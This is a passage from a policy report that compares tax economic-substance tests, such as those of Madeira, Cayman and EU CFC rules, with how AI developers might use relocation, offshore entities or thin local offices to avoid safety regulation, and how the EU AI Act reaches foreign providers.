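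The tax authority presumed companies' declarations were true and did not routinely ask for evidence that the employees existed. When the Commission opened its formal investigation, it reported that 30 to 40 percent of employees declared for 2012 and 2013 counted towards the quota of more than one company. That is around three times the share that Cabral and colleagues found in 2014. Directors with seats at many companies probably explain part of the gap, since the declarations could include board members, while the survey covers paid workers.

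Portugal argued that the law did not say the jobs had to be in Madeira, and that the job requirement existed only to exclude letter-box companies. For one type of holding company, it required no jobs at all. Authorities can also inspect companies often without checking their substance. Portugal pointed to several hundred tax inspections between 2015 and 2018, which had led to at least €100 million in corrections, but the Commission could not connect those corrections to its two concerns, where the profits came from and whether the jobs were real.

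The Commission ruled against Portugal in December 2020. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *State aid*, which reproduces the announcement, Portugal had to recover the money, with interest, from companies that had received more than €200,000 and could not link their earnings or jobs to activity in the region. EU state aid law imposes no fines, so a company that broke the conditions would only have to repay the aid it was not entitled to, plus interest.

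Even that took years. *Madeira loses appeal over Portugal's tax incentives at top EU court* (MLex, 2025) reports that Madeira's last challenge to the decision failed in January 2025. That November, a marine services company lost its case because the Portuguese authorities could not verify the jobs it had created (White, 2025, *Marine Co. Can't Get Madeira Tax Benefits, Top EU Court Says*). The EU's top court was still dealing with the recovery in May 2026, when it held that Portugal could not suspend enforcement against one of the recipients (McLoone, 2026, *Portugal Must Reclaim Illegal State Aid, EU Court Says*). By then, more than twelve years had passed since the tax years that the Commission first examined. A government can still collect unpaid tax after twelve years, but a safety regulator that learned so late that a developer's local office had been empty could do nothing about the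 models the developer had already released.

### Employment in the islands after 2019

Nobody has published a comparable study of the Caribbean and Channel Island tests. Cabral and colleagues chart total employment from 2016 to 2022 in the industries the tests cover, for Bermuda, Guernsey, Jersey, the Cayman Islands and Barbados. Their chart suggests little overall change after the laws took effect in 2019.

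The chart makes a large hiring boom unlikely, but it is otherwise weak evidence in either direction. Only five of the twelve jurisdictions publish the necessary figures, and the British Virgin Islands is not one of them. The totals include every bank and insurer that already had a full office, so a few hundred new jobs at previously empty companies could easily go unnoticed. The pandemic began a year after the laws took effect, which makes it even harder to guess what employment would have been without the laws. Madeira's total was also just as flat during a period when half the workforce changed.

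*The B.V.I., Cayman Islands, and Bermuda* (Mangeot and Aubee, 2024), written by lawyers who advise companies there, describes some changes that employment totals would miss. It reports that groups have moved intellectual property out of the three territories, in some cases to countries with special low tax rates for it, as one would expect from a law that presumes high-risk intellectual property companies fail the test. Groups have also restructured activities that depended on people or premises elsewhere. The paper reports significant growth in businesses that sell outsourced substance, and that private wealth structures and investment funds found the rules easier to manage. It gives no numbers, and other tax reforms were pushing intellectual property in the same direction, but its account fits what happened in Madeira, where many companies left and many of the rest met the requirement with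 part-time or shared staff.

### When substance becomes a way out of a stricter rule

Cayman tests the companies on its own register. Many larger economies instead put a substance test into their tax law, as an exemption from a rule against profit shifting. Under controlled foreign company (CFC) rules, the parent's home country taxes some of a low-taxed subsidiary's income, such as interest and royalties, as if the parent had earned it. EU countries must exempt a subsidiary in another European country if it carries on real activity. This is a benefit version of the test, since a subsidiary that fails it loses only the exemption.

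Gschossmann and Pfrang (2026), in *Do Substance Rules Have Substance?*, studied two occasions when EU countries introduced this exemption. The first followed the 2006 Cadbury Schweppes judgment, in which the EU's top court limited CFC rules to wholly artificial arrangements. The eleven member states with CFC rules then had to add an exemption. Gschossmann and Pfrang compared multinational groups based in those states with groups based in 17 countries without CFC rules. Their sample covered 12,878 groups from 2002 to 2009.

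After the judgment, the share of new subsidiaries that the affected groups placed in low-tax countries rose by 28 percent, or about 3.7 percentage points on an average of 13.1 percent. The number of new low-tax subsidiaries did not rise by a statistically significant amount, so the finding is about where groups put new companies, not how many they created. The effect was concentrated in 2006. Gschossmann and Pfrang suggest that groups needed to set up such a subsidiary only once, and that the financial crisis then held back further expansion.

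The new subsidiaries of affected groups had more fixed assets and higher staff costs than new subsidiaries of other groups in the same country and year, so they were not necessarily empty. This comparison is only descriptive, but it is what one would expect if groups were building just enough activity to qualify. Before 2006, the parent's country would have taxed the income even if the subsidiary had real activity. Afterwards, a group could escape that tax by paying for an office and some staff.

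The later change was a 2016 EU directive that required the remaining member states to adopt CFC rules with a substance exemption by the end of 2018. Gschossmann and Pfrang studied 13,638 existing low-tax subsidiaries between 2012 and 2019, comparing those whose groups were new to CFC rules with those whose groups already faced them. Fixed assets, such as buildings and equipment, did not change significantly. The number of employees rose by 2.9 percent, though this result did not hold up in every version of the analysis. Staff costs rose by 6.8 percent, a more robust result.

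For an average subsidiary, this means about two more employees and €189,000 more in staff costs. If the new employees accounted for all the extra cost, each would cost about €86,000 a year, compared with an average of €36,000 for existing staff. The subsidiaries may have hired senior people, given raises, or taken over the salaries of people who worked elsewhere in the group. Gschossmann and Pfrang think some of the rise could come from a change in reporting, but they could not test this directly.

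By contrast, employee numbers at higher-tax subsidiaries of groups new to the rules fell by 3.0 percent and staff costs by 3.9 percent, relative to similar subsidiaries of groups already under CFC rules. Gschossmann and Pfrang conclude that groups moved work between subsidiaries and did not expand overall. That is plausible, but their data do not follow individual workers and so cannot show that the same jobs moved.

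The findings also call for caution because Gschossmann and Pfrang could not see which subsidiaries legally qualified for the exemption. The average low-tax subsidiary in the sample had 77 employees, and the largest groups were in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and the United Kingdom, so many must have been ordinary businesses rather than paper subsidiaries. But employment and staff costs rose most in the subsidiaries with the strongest incentives, which were those with large tax savings, more passive income or little existing substance. A general hiring trend would be unlikely to follow that pattern.

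### Why another study finds more investment

*Substance-ial Investment Shifting*, by Doeleman at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, found a partly different result in data on group companies from 2014 to 2022. Fixed assets and employment rose in low-tax countries after substance rules were introduced, with no significant evidence that investment had moved away from high-tax countries. A later summary by Doeleman adds that groups kept fewer companies in low-tax countries and invested more in those that remained. The paper is still in progress, so these results may change.

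Timing could explain much of the disagreement about fixed assets. Gschossmann and Pfrang treat 2016 as the start of the new rules because companies already knew by then what was coming. But the deadline for adopting the rules was the end of 2018, so three of their four "after" years fall before it. A company can change an employment contract in a few weeks, but leasing and equipping a building takes much longer. Doeleman's data run three years longer, so they might include investment that came too late for the other study. Those years also include the pandemic, which could have distorted the results.

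Closures could produce the same difference. Suppose a group has four subsidiaries in low-tax countries, each with five employees and €1 million of equipment. It closes two and moves their people and equipment into the other two. Each remaining subsidiary now has twice the staff and assets, so an economist who looked only at the survivors would see substantial growth. Yet the group has hired nobody, bought nothing, and taken nothing from its high-tax subsidiaries. Doeleman's model predicts this kind of consolidation, although it also allows for new investment.

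The studies seem to conflict on new companies too because they examine different changes in the law. Gschossmann and Pfrang, who find low-tax countries attracting a larger share of new companies, study a 2006 change that required countries with strict rules to add an exemption, which made low-tax subsidiaries more useful. Doeleman, who finds groups keeping fewer, studies years when many countries were introducing a rule and its exemption together, which made empty subsidiaries less useful. The effect of a substance test therefore depends on what it replaces. If a government that closely supervises every foreign developer exempts those with a qualifying local office, it should expect more offices and less supervision. If it has no power over foreign developers, the same test might reduce the number of paper subsidiaries.

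Companies sometimes move real activity even when no rule requires local staff. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, studied a 2016 requirement that large multinationals privately report their activities in each country to European tax authorities. The requirement applied only above a size threshold, so they could compare groups on either side of it. Affected groups increased their physical assets and workforce, mainly in European countries with preferential tax regimes. They apparently wanted their profits to look more justified once the authorities could compare them with staff and assets. An AI regulator might get a similar reaction by requiring developers to report where their safety staff work, though it would have the same difficulty telling useful work from work done for show.

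Both Doeleman and Gschossmann and Pfrang conclude that groups use substance rules to keep shifting profits, but they disagree about how much real activity moves with the profits.

### Compliant countries and active companies

The official record mostly concerns governments. The OECD found most jurisdictions fully compliant in its fifth annual monitoring of the substance requirements, which it completed in November 2025 and published in February 2026. The two exceptions, Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands, will face closer monitoring.

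A jurisdiction can earn a good rating for having and applying a substance test that meets the international standard, even if the companies on its register lack capable staff and haven't changed how they work. The Commission had approved Madeira's job requirement years before it looked closely at how Portugal counted the jobs. A company can also pass a properly enforced test with outsourced staff and a well-documented board meeting, because the law allows both. An AI regulator would need to distinguish between adopting a test, enforcing it and changing what companies do. An international body could certify that a country had adopted a safety substance test without knowing whether any developer's local staff had ever delayed a model.

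Enforcement has become more active. Conyers reports that enforcement actions and fines rose sharply in Cayman in 2024, with companies penalized for not carrying out their core activities in the Islands, for lacking premises and staff there, and for filing late. *Economic substance*, written by Appleby lawyers in The Royal Gazette, says that Bermuda's registrar at first pursued companies that had declared their own failures, but later began auditing declarations and found undisclosed failures. Mangeot and Aubee describe significantly more investigations in all three territories.

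None of these lawyers says how many companies the authorities investigated, fined or removed from the register. Law firms also earn fees from compliance work, so they have some reason to emphasise the danger. Without the number of audits and the share of companies that failed them, more fines could mean that companies are behaving worse, that authorities are looking harder, or that more reports are arriving late.

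The Bermuda column is more useful on how companies fail. Most often, they put themselves in the wrong category or leave out a second activity. A company that mainly lends, for example, may declare only its financing business and forget a small amount of intellectual property. Others hold too few board meetings in Bermuda, lack qualified full-time employees there, or have inadequate outsourcing arrangements. The lawyers say that most companies facing enforcement understood the requirements but had not taken the steps needed to meet them. Most of these failings show up in documents, and the column does not mention boards that merely approve a parent's decisions.

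### The EU's abandoned shell-company law

The European Union also tried to create a common test for companies inside its borders. In December 2021 the European Commission proposed the Unshell Directive, which targeted companies with mostly passive, cross-border income and outsourced management. They would have had to report whether they had their own premises, an active bank account in the EU, and either a qualified local director or mostly local staff. A company that failed the test could have lost its benefits under tax treaties and EU tax directives.

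EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and the governments never agreed on Unshell. In June 2025 they stopped work on it, partly because they thought changes to existing reporting rules could achieve much the same result. The Commission later listed the proposal for withdrawal. Unshell therefore offers no evidence about how companies respond to such a test, but it shows how hard it is for governments to agree on one when some of them benefit from hosting the companies. A common European safety test might be easier to adopt, since most EU legislation outside tax does not need unanimity.

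The United Arab Emirates probably dropped its filing requirement because its new corporate tax meant the OECD standard no longer applied, not because the test had failed.

### How AI developers might respond

AI developers would probably respond to a substance test in some of the same ways, and sharing staff would be among the cheapest. A service firm could offer the same experienced safety officer to ten developers, just as Madeira's companies shared workers and directors. A ban on double counting, like Cayman's, would not help if two of the developers had serious incidents in the same week, because each would need the officer full time. Regulators could at least find the overlap by comparing payroll records across developers, as Cabral and colleagues did with worker numbers. They would need access to those records from the start, because Portugal's declarations were of little use to the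 Commission years later.

Relabelling would be harder to detect. A developer's local office might already employ lawyers, sales engineers and government relations staff, and the developer could retitle several of them as safety staff overnight. Gschossmann and Pfrang found a rise in staff costs without an equally clear rise in headcount, which is a reason not to rely on payroll totals. A developer could spend more on local salaries while still running its evaluations elsewhere. A regulator would learn more from evidence of the work itself, such as who ran a particular test and who received the results.

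A developer could also transfer real safety staff from another office. For a tax authority this can be a success, because the people are now in the same place as the profit, but it could make safety worse. If a developer moved six of its twenty model evaluators from its main laboratory to a new subsidiary abroad, the host country would count six new safety jobs. The developer would still have twenty evaluators, and six of them would now work further from the engineers who build the models. The host country's regulator would need figures for the whole group to see that no evaluators had been added, and would have to ask whether the six could still get access to unreleased models.

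Finally, a developer could gain legitimacy at little cost. Madeira's companies could keep most of their tax advantage by paying for some ordinary office jobs, and the Cadbury Schweppes exemption gave companies with modest local activity legal protection from another country's tax. If twenty local employees cost a developer $10 million a year and a month's delay to a major model would cost it $200 million, the developer would readily pay for the employees to avoid the delay. It might then point to its fully staffed office whenever the regulator asked for more. Raising the required headcount to forty would double the staffing cost without giving any of the employees the power to stop a release.

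## Do AI companies use nominal entities or relocation to avoid oversight?

AI companies do move their legal seats, divide work among affiliates and sell into countries where they have no office. In the cases that reporters and researchers have documented, they mostly did so to get investors, chips or a stock exchange listing. Nobody appears to have shown that a developer used a nominal entity to escape a safety rule.

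A company can distance itself from a regulator in four ways. It can relocate entirely, moving its staff, equipment and money to another country. It can move only its legal seat, registering the parent company elsewhere while its staff stay where they are. It can split its activities among affiliates, for example by training a model in one country and selling it through a company in another. Or it can serve a market from abroad without registering anything there. A substance test is most useful against legal seats and affiliates without real staff or decision-making. It is less useful against a developer that really relocates, because its staff and decision-making move too, or against one that serves the market from abroad, because there is no local entity to test unless the law makes an office a condition of entry.

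### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that the leading American developers probably could not relocate even if they badly wanted to. A company that moved its headquarters but kept renting computers from American cloud providers would still depend on firms that must obey the US government. To escape US control, it would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its model weights.

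The president can block most of a developer's move abroad without asking Congress. The Export Administration Regulations cover advanced AI chips, and sending a controlled item out of the country counts as an export even if the owner stays the same, so a developer could need permission to move its own hardware. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and stop transactions in which a foreign country or person has an interest, if there is an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. A developer could hardly set up a foreign headquarters without leases, bank transfers and contracts with foreigners, so the president could use this law even if the chips stayed in the United States. Executives who defied either law could go to prison.

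Leaving the United States in secret would be close to impossible. Smugglers often move AI chips in batches of a few thousand, but a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of people. It could abandon its American assets and start again abroad, but chip manufacturers depend on American equipment and software, so the US government could press them not to supply the company. Major international banks would also refuse its business to protect their own access to the United States. If the company took its model weights illegally, it would look suspicious because it would soon have a highly capable model without having done the training needed to produce one.

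Redwood Research also expects that if an AI company left, a public outcry would push the president to act. It compares such a departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin moving to Canada. It thinks the government would probably block even a move to an allied country, since it has pressured allies over chip exports to China and sanctions on Iran.

The legal argument seems strong. A court ruling against President Trump's tariffs limited one use of IEEPA, but Redwood Research considers that case different because tariffs are taxes and a freeze is an outright restriction. The evidence on chips is weaker because Redwood Research found no good estimates of where each developer's computing power is. It relies partly on Microsoft, Amazon and Google having almost all their AI data centres in the United States.

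A larger limitation is that a government can keep a developer at home without supervising its safety. Redwood Research's reasons for blocking a departure mostly concern technological dominance. American developers looking for lighter rules may not want to leave anyway. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold say Trump's January 2025 executive order, which rescinded several safety and transparency measures, may encourage companies to move operations into the United States.

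A developer could still relocate for other reasons. In a securities filing in late 2026, Anthropic warned that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to selective government action against it, including on staff visas (Rahman, *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump*). Austrian politicians had already asked the EU to offer the company a new home, though Knudsen (2026), in *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, questioned how realistic that was. Both episodes concern conflict with a government, not an attempt to escape safety rules. Visa restrictions could even cause an unplanned relocation if foreign researchers had to work from offices abroad.

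### Gradual moves and smaller developers

Redwood Research discusses gradual departures only briefly. It expects a substantial backlash if a company slowly moved employees and data centres abroad, and thinks the company would still struggle to end its dependence on American banks and cloud providers. But the prediction of a public outcry depends on a dramatic event, which a gradual move might not involve.

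A developer with one million chips in the United States could buy 500,000 more each year and place 300,000 of them abroad. After five years it would have two million chips at home and 1.5 million abroad, without having moved any. The president could restrict further exports in any of those years, but officials would first have to recognise that what looked like ordinary expansion was the start of a departure. A Biden administration rule required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the United States, but the government has since rescinded it. An American parent company would still be subject to American law, so the developer would gain more bargaining power than independence.

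Redwood Research's argument covers only frontier developers. A start-up with 80 employees may own no chips and could switch from an American cloud provider to a foreign one. The same export and emergency laws would apply, but the government might not use them, because the start-up's departure would not make front-page news or alarm national security officials.

Large companies have also threatened to stop serving a market, which is much easier than relocating. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if it found the rules too burdensome. OpenAI stayed, and now serves Europe through an Irish subsidiary. Even if American developers cannot credibly threaten to relocate, as Redwood Research concludes, they could still withhold a product.

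### Manus and the limits of moving to Singapore

The clearest recent example of relocation is Manus, a much smaller company that makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as coding or market research with little supervision. The agent runs on existing Western models, and Manus does not train its own, according to *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026). Xiao Hong founded its parent company, Butterfly Effect, in 2022, with a Chinese engineering team in Wuhan and Beijing, according to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026).

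In July 2025, four months after launching its agent, Manus announced that it had moved from Beijing to Singapore. It reincorporated its parent company there and, according to the law firm O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026), also moved its core employees.

Crellin reports that the move got around American restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms and Chinese limits on start-ups sending intellectual property and capital abroad. Gordon (2026), in *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*, suggests that Manus may also have wanted easier access to advanced chips. The US Treasury was reportedly looking into an earlier funding round that included the American investor Benchmark. None of these motives involves AI safety rules.

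Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying Manus, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. Associated Press' *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025) reported Meta's promise that no Chinese ownership would continue. Meta also said that most of the staff worked in Singapore and that Manus would end its operations in China. That last promise suggests that Manus still had some operations in China, although Crellin writes that it shut its Chinese offices in July.

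The companies completed the deal in late December. On 8 January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine the deal, according to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026). The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* reports that in March the authorities barred Xiao and co-founder Ji Yichao from leaving China. On 27 April, the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, ordered all the parties to withdraw. The office that reviews foreign investment for national security issued a one-line statement that gave no reasons, according to Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026). China had never before used the rules for these reviews to undo a completed deal, according to O'Melveny.

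Formally, an American company had bought a Singaporean one, but the order referred to the Manus "project" rather than a particular legal entity. O'Melveny reads this as a sign that the authorities were looking past the corporate form to the Chinese business behind it. Gordon reports that the authorities had already pointed to Manus's continued reliance on Chinese talent and technology.

Undoing the sale took months. Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team, and Chinese backers such as Tencent had received their share of the money. In early June, Meta cut Manus off from its internal data systems (The Business Times' *Meta starts unwinding Singapore-based Manus deal by splitting operations, data* (2026)). Early investors planned to buy the company back for $2 billion, and Manus considered becoming a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times' *Manus original investors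 plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026)). In August, Manus told users that the separation meant deleting some data going back to late December (eNCA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026)). In September, Caixin's *Manus Resumes Independent Operations After Meta Deal Collapses* (2026) reported that Manus was operating independently again under its founders.

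Manus was more than a paper company in Singapore. If most of its staff worked there, as Meta said, it could probably have passed a Cayman-style test, but passing would not have protected it from China's government, which had stronger means of pressure than any rule about offices. Some of the investors were Chinese, and the government could stop the founders from travelling and forbid the deal on national security grounds without explaining why. O'Melveny notes that technology export controls and data transfer rules would not have let officials reverse the sale. Safety regulators in most countries have no comparable power over a foreign company and would have to justify their decisions.

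The case shows how quickly a determined government can act based on where people built a technology, even if the company is registered elsewhere. China ordered the deal reversed about four months after it closed, far faster than the EU's efforts to recover tax benefits in Madeira.

China has since tightened its rules on overseas investment, with new regulations that took effect on 1 July 2026 and provide for what the government calls "full-process supervision". Advisers told Lim and Loo (2026), in *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion*, that Chinese firms would still expand through Singapore, but that many investors had concluded that moving there before selling to an American technology giant might no longer work. Gordon expects some founders to start their companies abroad instead. Any government would find that harder to challenge, because there would be no earlier headquarters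 or domestic research team to point to.

### Cayman parents and Chinese laboratories

Several leading Chinese AI companies have for years been registered in one place while working in another. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are all registered in the Cayman Islands, according to The Decoder. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi chatbot, has had a Cayman entity with its operating assets in mainland China, according to The Next Web's *$20bn Kimi developer Moonshot abandons VIE structure for HK listing*.

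They chose these structures because China restricts foreign ownership in sectors such as internet services and telecoms. In a variable interest entity (VIE), foreign investors buy shares in an offshore company, which controls the Chinese business through contracts. This gets around the ownership limits and lets the group list its shares outside mainland China. Caixin (2026) reports that MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, listed in Hong Kong with a Cayman structure of this kind.

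Chinese regulators still have authority over the laboratory despite the company's Cayman seat, because the engineers and equipment remain in China. The Cayman seat would not help a foreign safety regulator, since the company there may have nobody who understands the models. If that company only holds shares, it might pass Cayman's reduced economic substance test without hiring anyone.

China is pushing some of these companies to bring their legal seats home. Its securities regulator signalled, partly because of Manus, that companies registered abroad could find it harder to get approval for a stock market listing. StepFun plans to unwind its offshore structure, according to The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. Moonshot told investors in May 2026 that it would begin dismantling its own structure ahead of a planned Hong Kong listing, according to Bloomberg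 Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The Decoder reports that the change would take six to twelve months and could make it harder to raise foreign capital.

This resembles a benefit version of the substance test, although China uses it to control investment, not for safety. The Chinese regulator is telling companies to move their legal seat to where their people are, whereas Cayman's law requires a company to bring its people to its legal seat. Moving a legal seat costs much less than moving a laboratory, and the regulator can insist on it because the companies want permission to list. An AI regulator could use a similar condition if it controlled something that developers wanted as much.

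Moving its legal seat does not always get a company what it wants. Gordon writes that TikTok set up its international headquarters in Singapore while facing threats of a US ban, and that the clothing retailer Shein became a Singaporean company before a planned New York listing. TikTok still had to deal with the ban, and Shein had not listed anywhere by April 2026.

### Dividing the work among affiliates

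Chinese groups have obtained American technology through affiliates. *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms* (Constantin, 2026), published in July 2026, describes a Financial Times investigation in which OpenAI and Google confirmed that they supplied advanced AI services to Singapore-registered subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although all three parents are on a US Defense Department list of companies with alleged ties to the Chinese military. The case shows that it can matter a great deal which company in a group signs the contract. It does not show that the subsidiaries were nominal entities, since they may be entirely real businesses.

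Singapore has become sensitive about such arrangements. In November 2026, as the United States prepared a rule on China's remote use of AI chips through South-east Asian data centres, Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using a link to the country to get around other countries' laws (Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Singapore is also investigating Megaspeed, a local cloud computing firm, amid questions about possible breaches of US chip controls. In a separate fraud case, prosecutors have charged five people over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips (Tatlow and Feng, in *Explained*). These cases too concern access to American technology rather than the safety of AI development.

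The possibilities for avoiding safety law are mostly theoretical so far. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) searched the EU AI Act for loopholes that companies could exploit. They use the term "avoision" for conduct that complies with the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. Their taxonomy has three levels, in which a company can try to stay outside the Act altogether, fit into one of its exemptions, or move into a category with lighter duties. Many of their examples involve software design, but a few depend on how a company arranges its business.

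One way to avoid oversight is to use the Act's exemption for systems and models that companies develop solely for scientific research. A corporate group could label commercially useful work as research, publish little of it, and ignore the transfer of results to a product team. The exemption does not require a separate research company, but having one would make the label more convincing. A substance test would not prevent this, because the research company could have excellent staff and laboratories.

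Another uses the difference between a provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. The provider has most of the duties, but a customer can become the provider by changing a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk. Developers therefore have a reason to describe the intended purpose narrowly and leave responsibility for other uses to somebody else. Microsoft did something similar under data protection law when it argued that a school, not Microsoft, had to tell students how their data was used. A corporate group might try this internally by having a thinly staffed affiliate make the change and take on the duties. Yew and colleagues do not discuss that variant, but a substance test would be most useful there because the affiliate would be legally responsible for a system it might not be able to fix.

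A group could also train its models through a company outside the EU. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but it is unclear whether copyright law covers training outside the EU. Yew and colleagues expect some companies to exploit this uncertainty. Training abroad would help them avoid copyright claims more than safety duties.

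### Selling from abroad

A developer can offer a chatbot to people in a country where it has no company, employees or servers. DeepSeek, for example, reached European users without an EU office. An online business may never have needed a local office, so the lack of one does not show that it is avoiding oversight. The AI Act applies to foreign providers that place systems on the EU market, even if they have no office there, although their absence can make the law harder to enforce.

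Yew and colleagues also suggest how a company might try to avoid the Act's duties. The Act covers a foreign AI system if people in the EU use its output. Suppose a lender in Spain sends loan applications to an affiliate on another continent. An AI system there scores each applicant, an employee reads the score and writes a decision, and only the decision returns to Spain. The group could argue that the EU received a human judgment and no AI output. That argument might fail, because the Act's preamble refers to output intended for use in the EU and says the aim is to prevent circumvention. If it succeeded, a substance test would not help, because the scheme depends on having a real employee abroad.

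In the regulatory game that Lancieri and colleagues describe, a government that faces evasion either tolerates it or extends its enforcement, including to conduct abroad. Often only some companies comply, because the government lacks the technical skill or political will to close the gaps. Those that comply then bear costs that their competitors avoid.

The model has four possible international outcomes: separate national rules with some arbitrage between them, agreed common rules, one strict jurisdiction whose rules companies follow everywhere, or markets so different that each needs its own product. Lancieri and colleagues expect countries to keep control where it matters most to them and cooperate selectively, which would let companies choose between regulators for some time.

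They also argue that some companies capture a regulator instead of moving away from it, as technology companies did with the Irish privacy regulator, preventing enforcement of European data protection law. A company that has captured its regulator has good reason to open a local office and may be happy to staff it well. They also note that Meta and Apple have delayed or withheld some AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty, but that is not evasion.

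### How large the problem is

AI companies' use of corporate structures to avoid safety rules looks like a small problem today. Yew and colleagues found little documented avoidance under the AI Act in 2025, and the known cases from 2026 involve other rules. But this is weak reassurance, because companies have had few binding safety rules to avoid. Even the federal review of new models that Trump ordered in June 2026 was voluntary, according to eNCA. Successful avoidance might also go undocumented because it looks like an ordinary foreign office.

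Smaller companies that build products on other people's models are the most likely to move. They own little equipment, so they can relocate quickly, as Manus did when it moved its headquarters in one summer. Smaller companies also have more to gain relative to their size. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that complying with the AI Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems, which would matter to a start-up but be trivial for a frontier developer. Chinese companies with customers abroad are also likely to move, since many already have offshore companies and advisers who know how to set them up, but the Chinese government has made moving more difficult.

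Those companies are not necessarily the most dangerous. If a start-up relocates but its agent is built on another company's model, that company has not moved, and a regulator may still be able to act against it. But if the model's weights are downloadable, the start-up does not need the developer's cooperation, and the regulator may have nobody else to approach.

Frontier developers could do more damage but are less likely to move. For them, the more realistic concern is a local office with no power over releases. They could set one up in a few weeks, and no president would have a reason to stop them.

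## How do current AI laws reach developers that have no real local office?

Current AI laws mostly reach developers that have no local office without requiring them to open one. They cover everyone who supplies a market, require foreign companies to appoint a local representative, treat a corporate group as one developer, or restrict the chips and cloud services the group can buy. These methods make many paper subsidiaries pointless, because the duties apply wherever a company registers and however few people it employs there. They do much less to ensure that a regulator can reach someone with authority over a model.

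### Supplying the EU market

The EU AI Act covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A company that has somebody else develop a model is also a provider if it markets the model under its own name, according to the definition in SpringLex's *Article 22 Authorised representatives of providers of high-risk AI systems*. The Act also covers free models supplied as part of a commercial activity.

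The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties overlap with the core safety activities that a substance test would cover, but the Act does not specify where the provider must do this work, so a developer can run every evaluation in San Francisco and still comply.

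The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but it did not propose changing the start date for general-purpose models.

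The Commission has strong formal powers. The enforcement provisions listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 54* let it demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and request measures from the provider, which can include withdrawing the model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

A corporate group might try to reduce the fine by making a small subsidiary the provider. If the subsidiary has a turnover of €20 million, 3 percent is only €600,000, so the maximum fine would be €15 million. If the fine were instead based on a group turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The article on fines refers to the provider's turnover without mentioning affiliates, so the group could argue that only the subsidiary's turnover counts. That argument might well fail, since EU competition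 law has long treated a parent and the subsidiaries it controls as a single undertaking.

Collecting a fine from a company with no local office is harder than imposing one. Data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands have fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no European office, about €90 million in total. The company called the Dutch fine unenforceable. A large AI developer would have a weaker basis for that claim because it has European customers and cloud contracts to lose. A developer that gives its model weights away may have neither, and an order to withdraw the model would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

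A developer can also try to stay out of the EU market by clearly barring others from distributing or using its model there. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that still builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU counts as the model's provider. The regulator can hold that company responsible, but it may be a small firm that has never seen the training data and cannot retrain the model.

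### What an EU representative can do

The Act also tries to give the authorities a local contact. Foreign providers of high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models must appoint an authorised representative, a person or firm in the EU that deals with regulators on their behalf. Friedl (2025) notes that EU data protection and product safety laws already used such representatives.

A provider of a general-purpose model must appoint its authorised representative in writing before placing the model on the market, and must enable the representative to carry out its tasks, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*. The version of *Article 54* on another site includes an exemption for models with publicly available weights and a free, open-source licence. The exemption does not cover models that present systemic risk, so a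 developer that released a frontier model openly would still have to appoint a representative.

The representative must check that the provider has prepared its technical documentation and met its other obligations, keep a copy of that documentation for ten years, supply information when the EU's AI Office requests it and gives reasons, and cooperate with the authorities. The authorities can contact the representative as well as the provider, or instead of it. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office why.

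That duty to resign is the representative's only real means of putting pressure on the provider. A resignation alerts the regulator and leaves the provider without the representative it needs, which could be embarrassing for a developer about to release a model. But the representative must first know that something is wrong. A law firm that receives a 200-page evaluation report can confirm that it covers the required subjects, but will rarely know whether the testers left out an alarming result.

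Any person or company in the EU that agrees to the written mandate can serve as the representative under the Act, including a law firm or a company with almost no staff. The Act does not require a minimum number of employees, technical qualifications or authority over the provider. Suppose the AI Office learns that criminals are using a model to attack hospitals. It can call the representative in Brussels, who can call the developer in California but has no right to shut the model down, even if nobody there answers.

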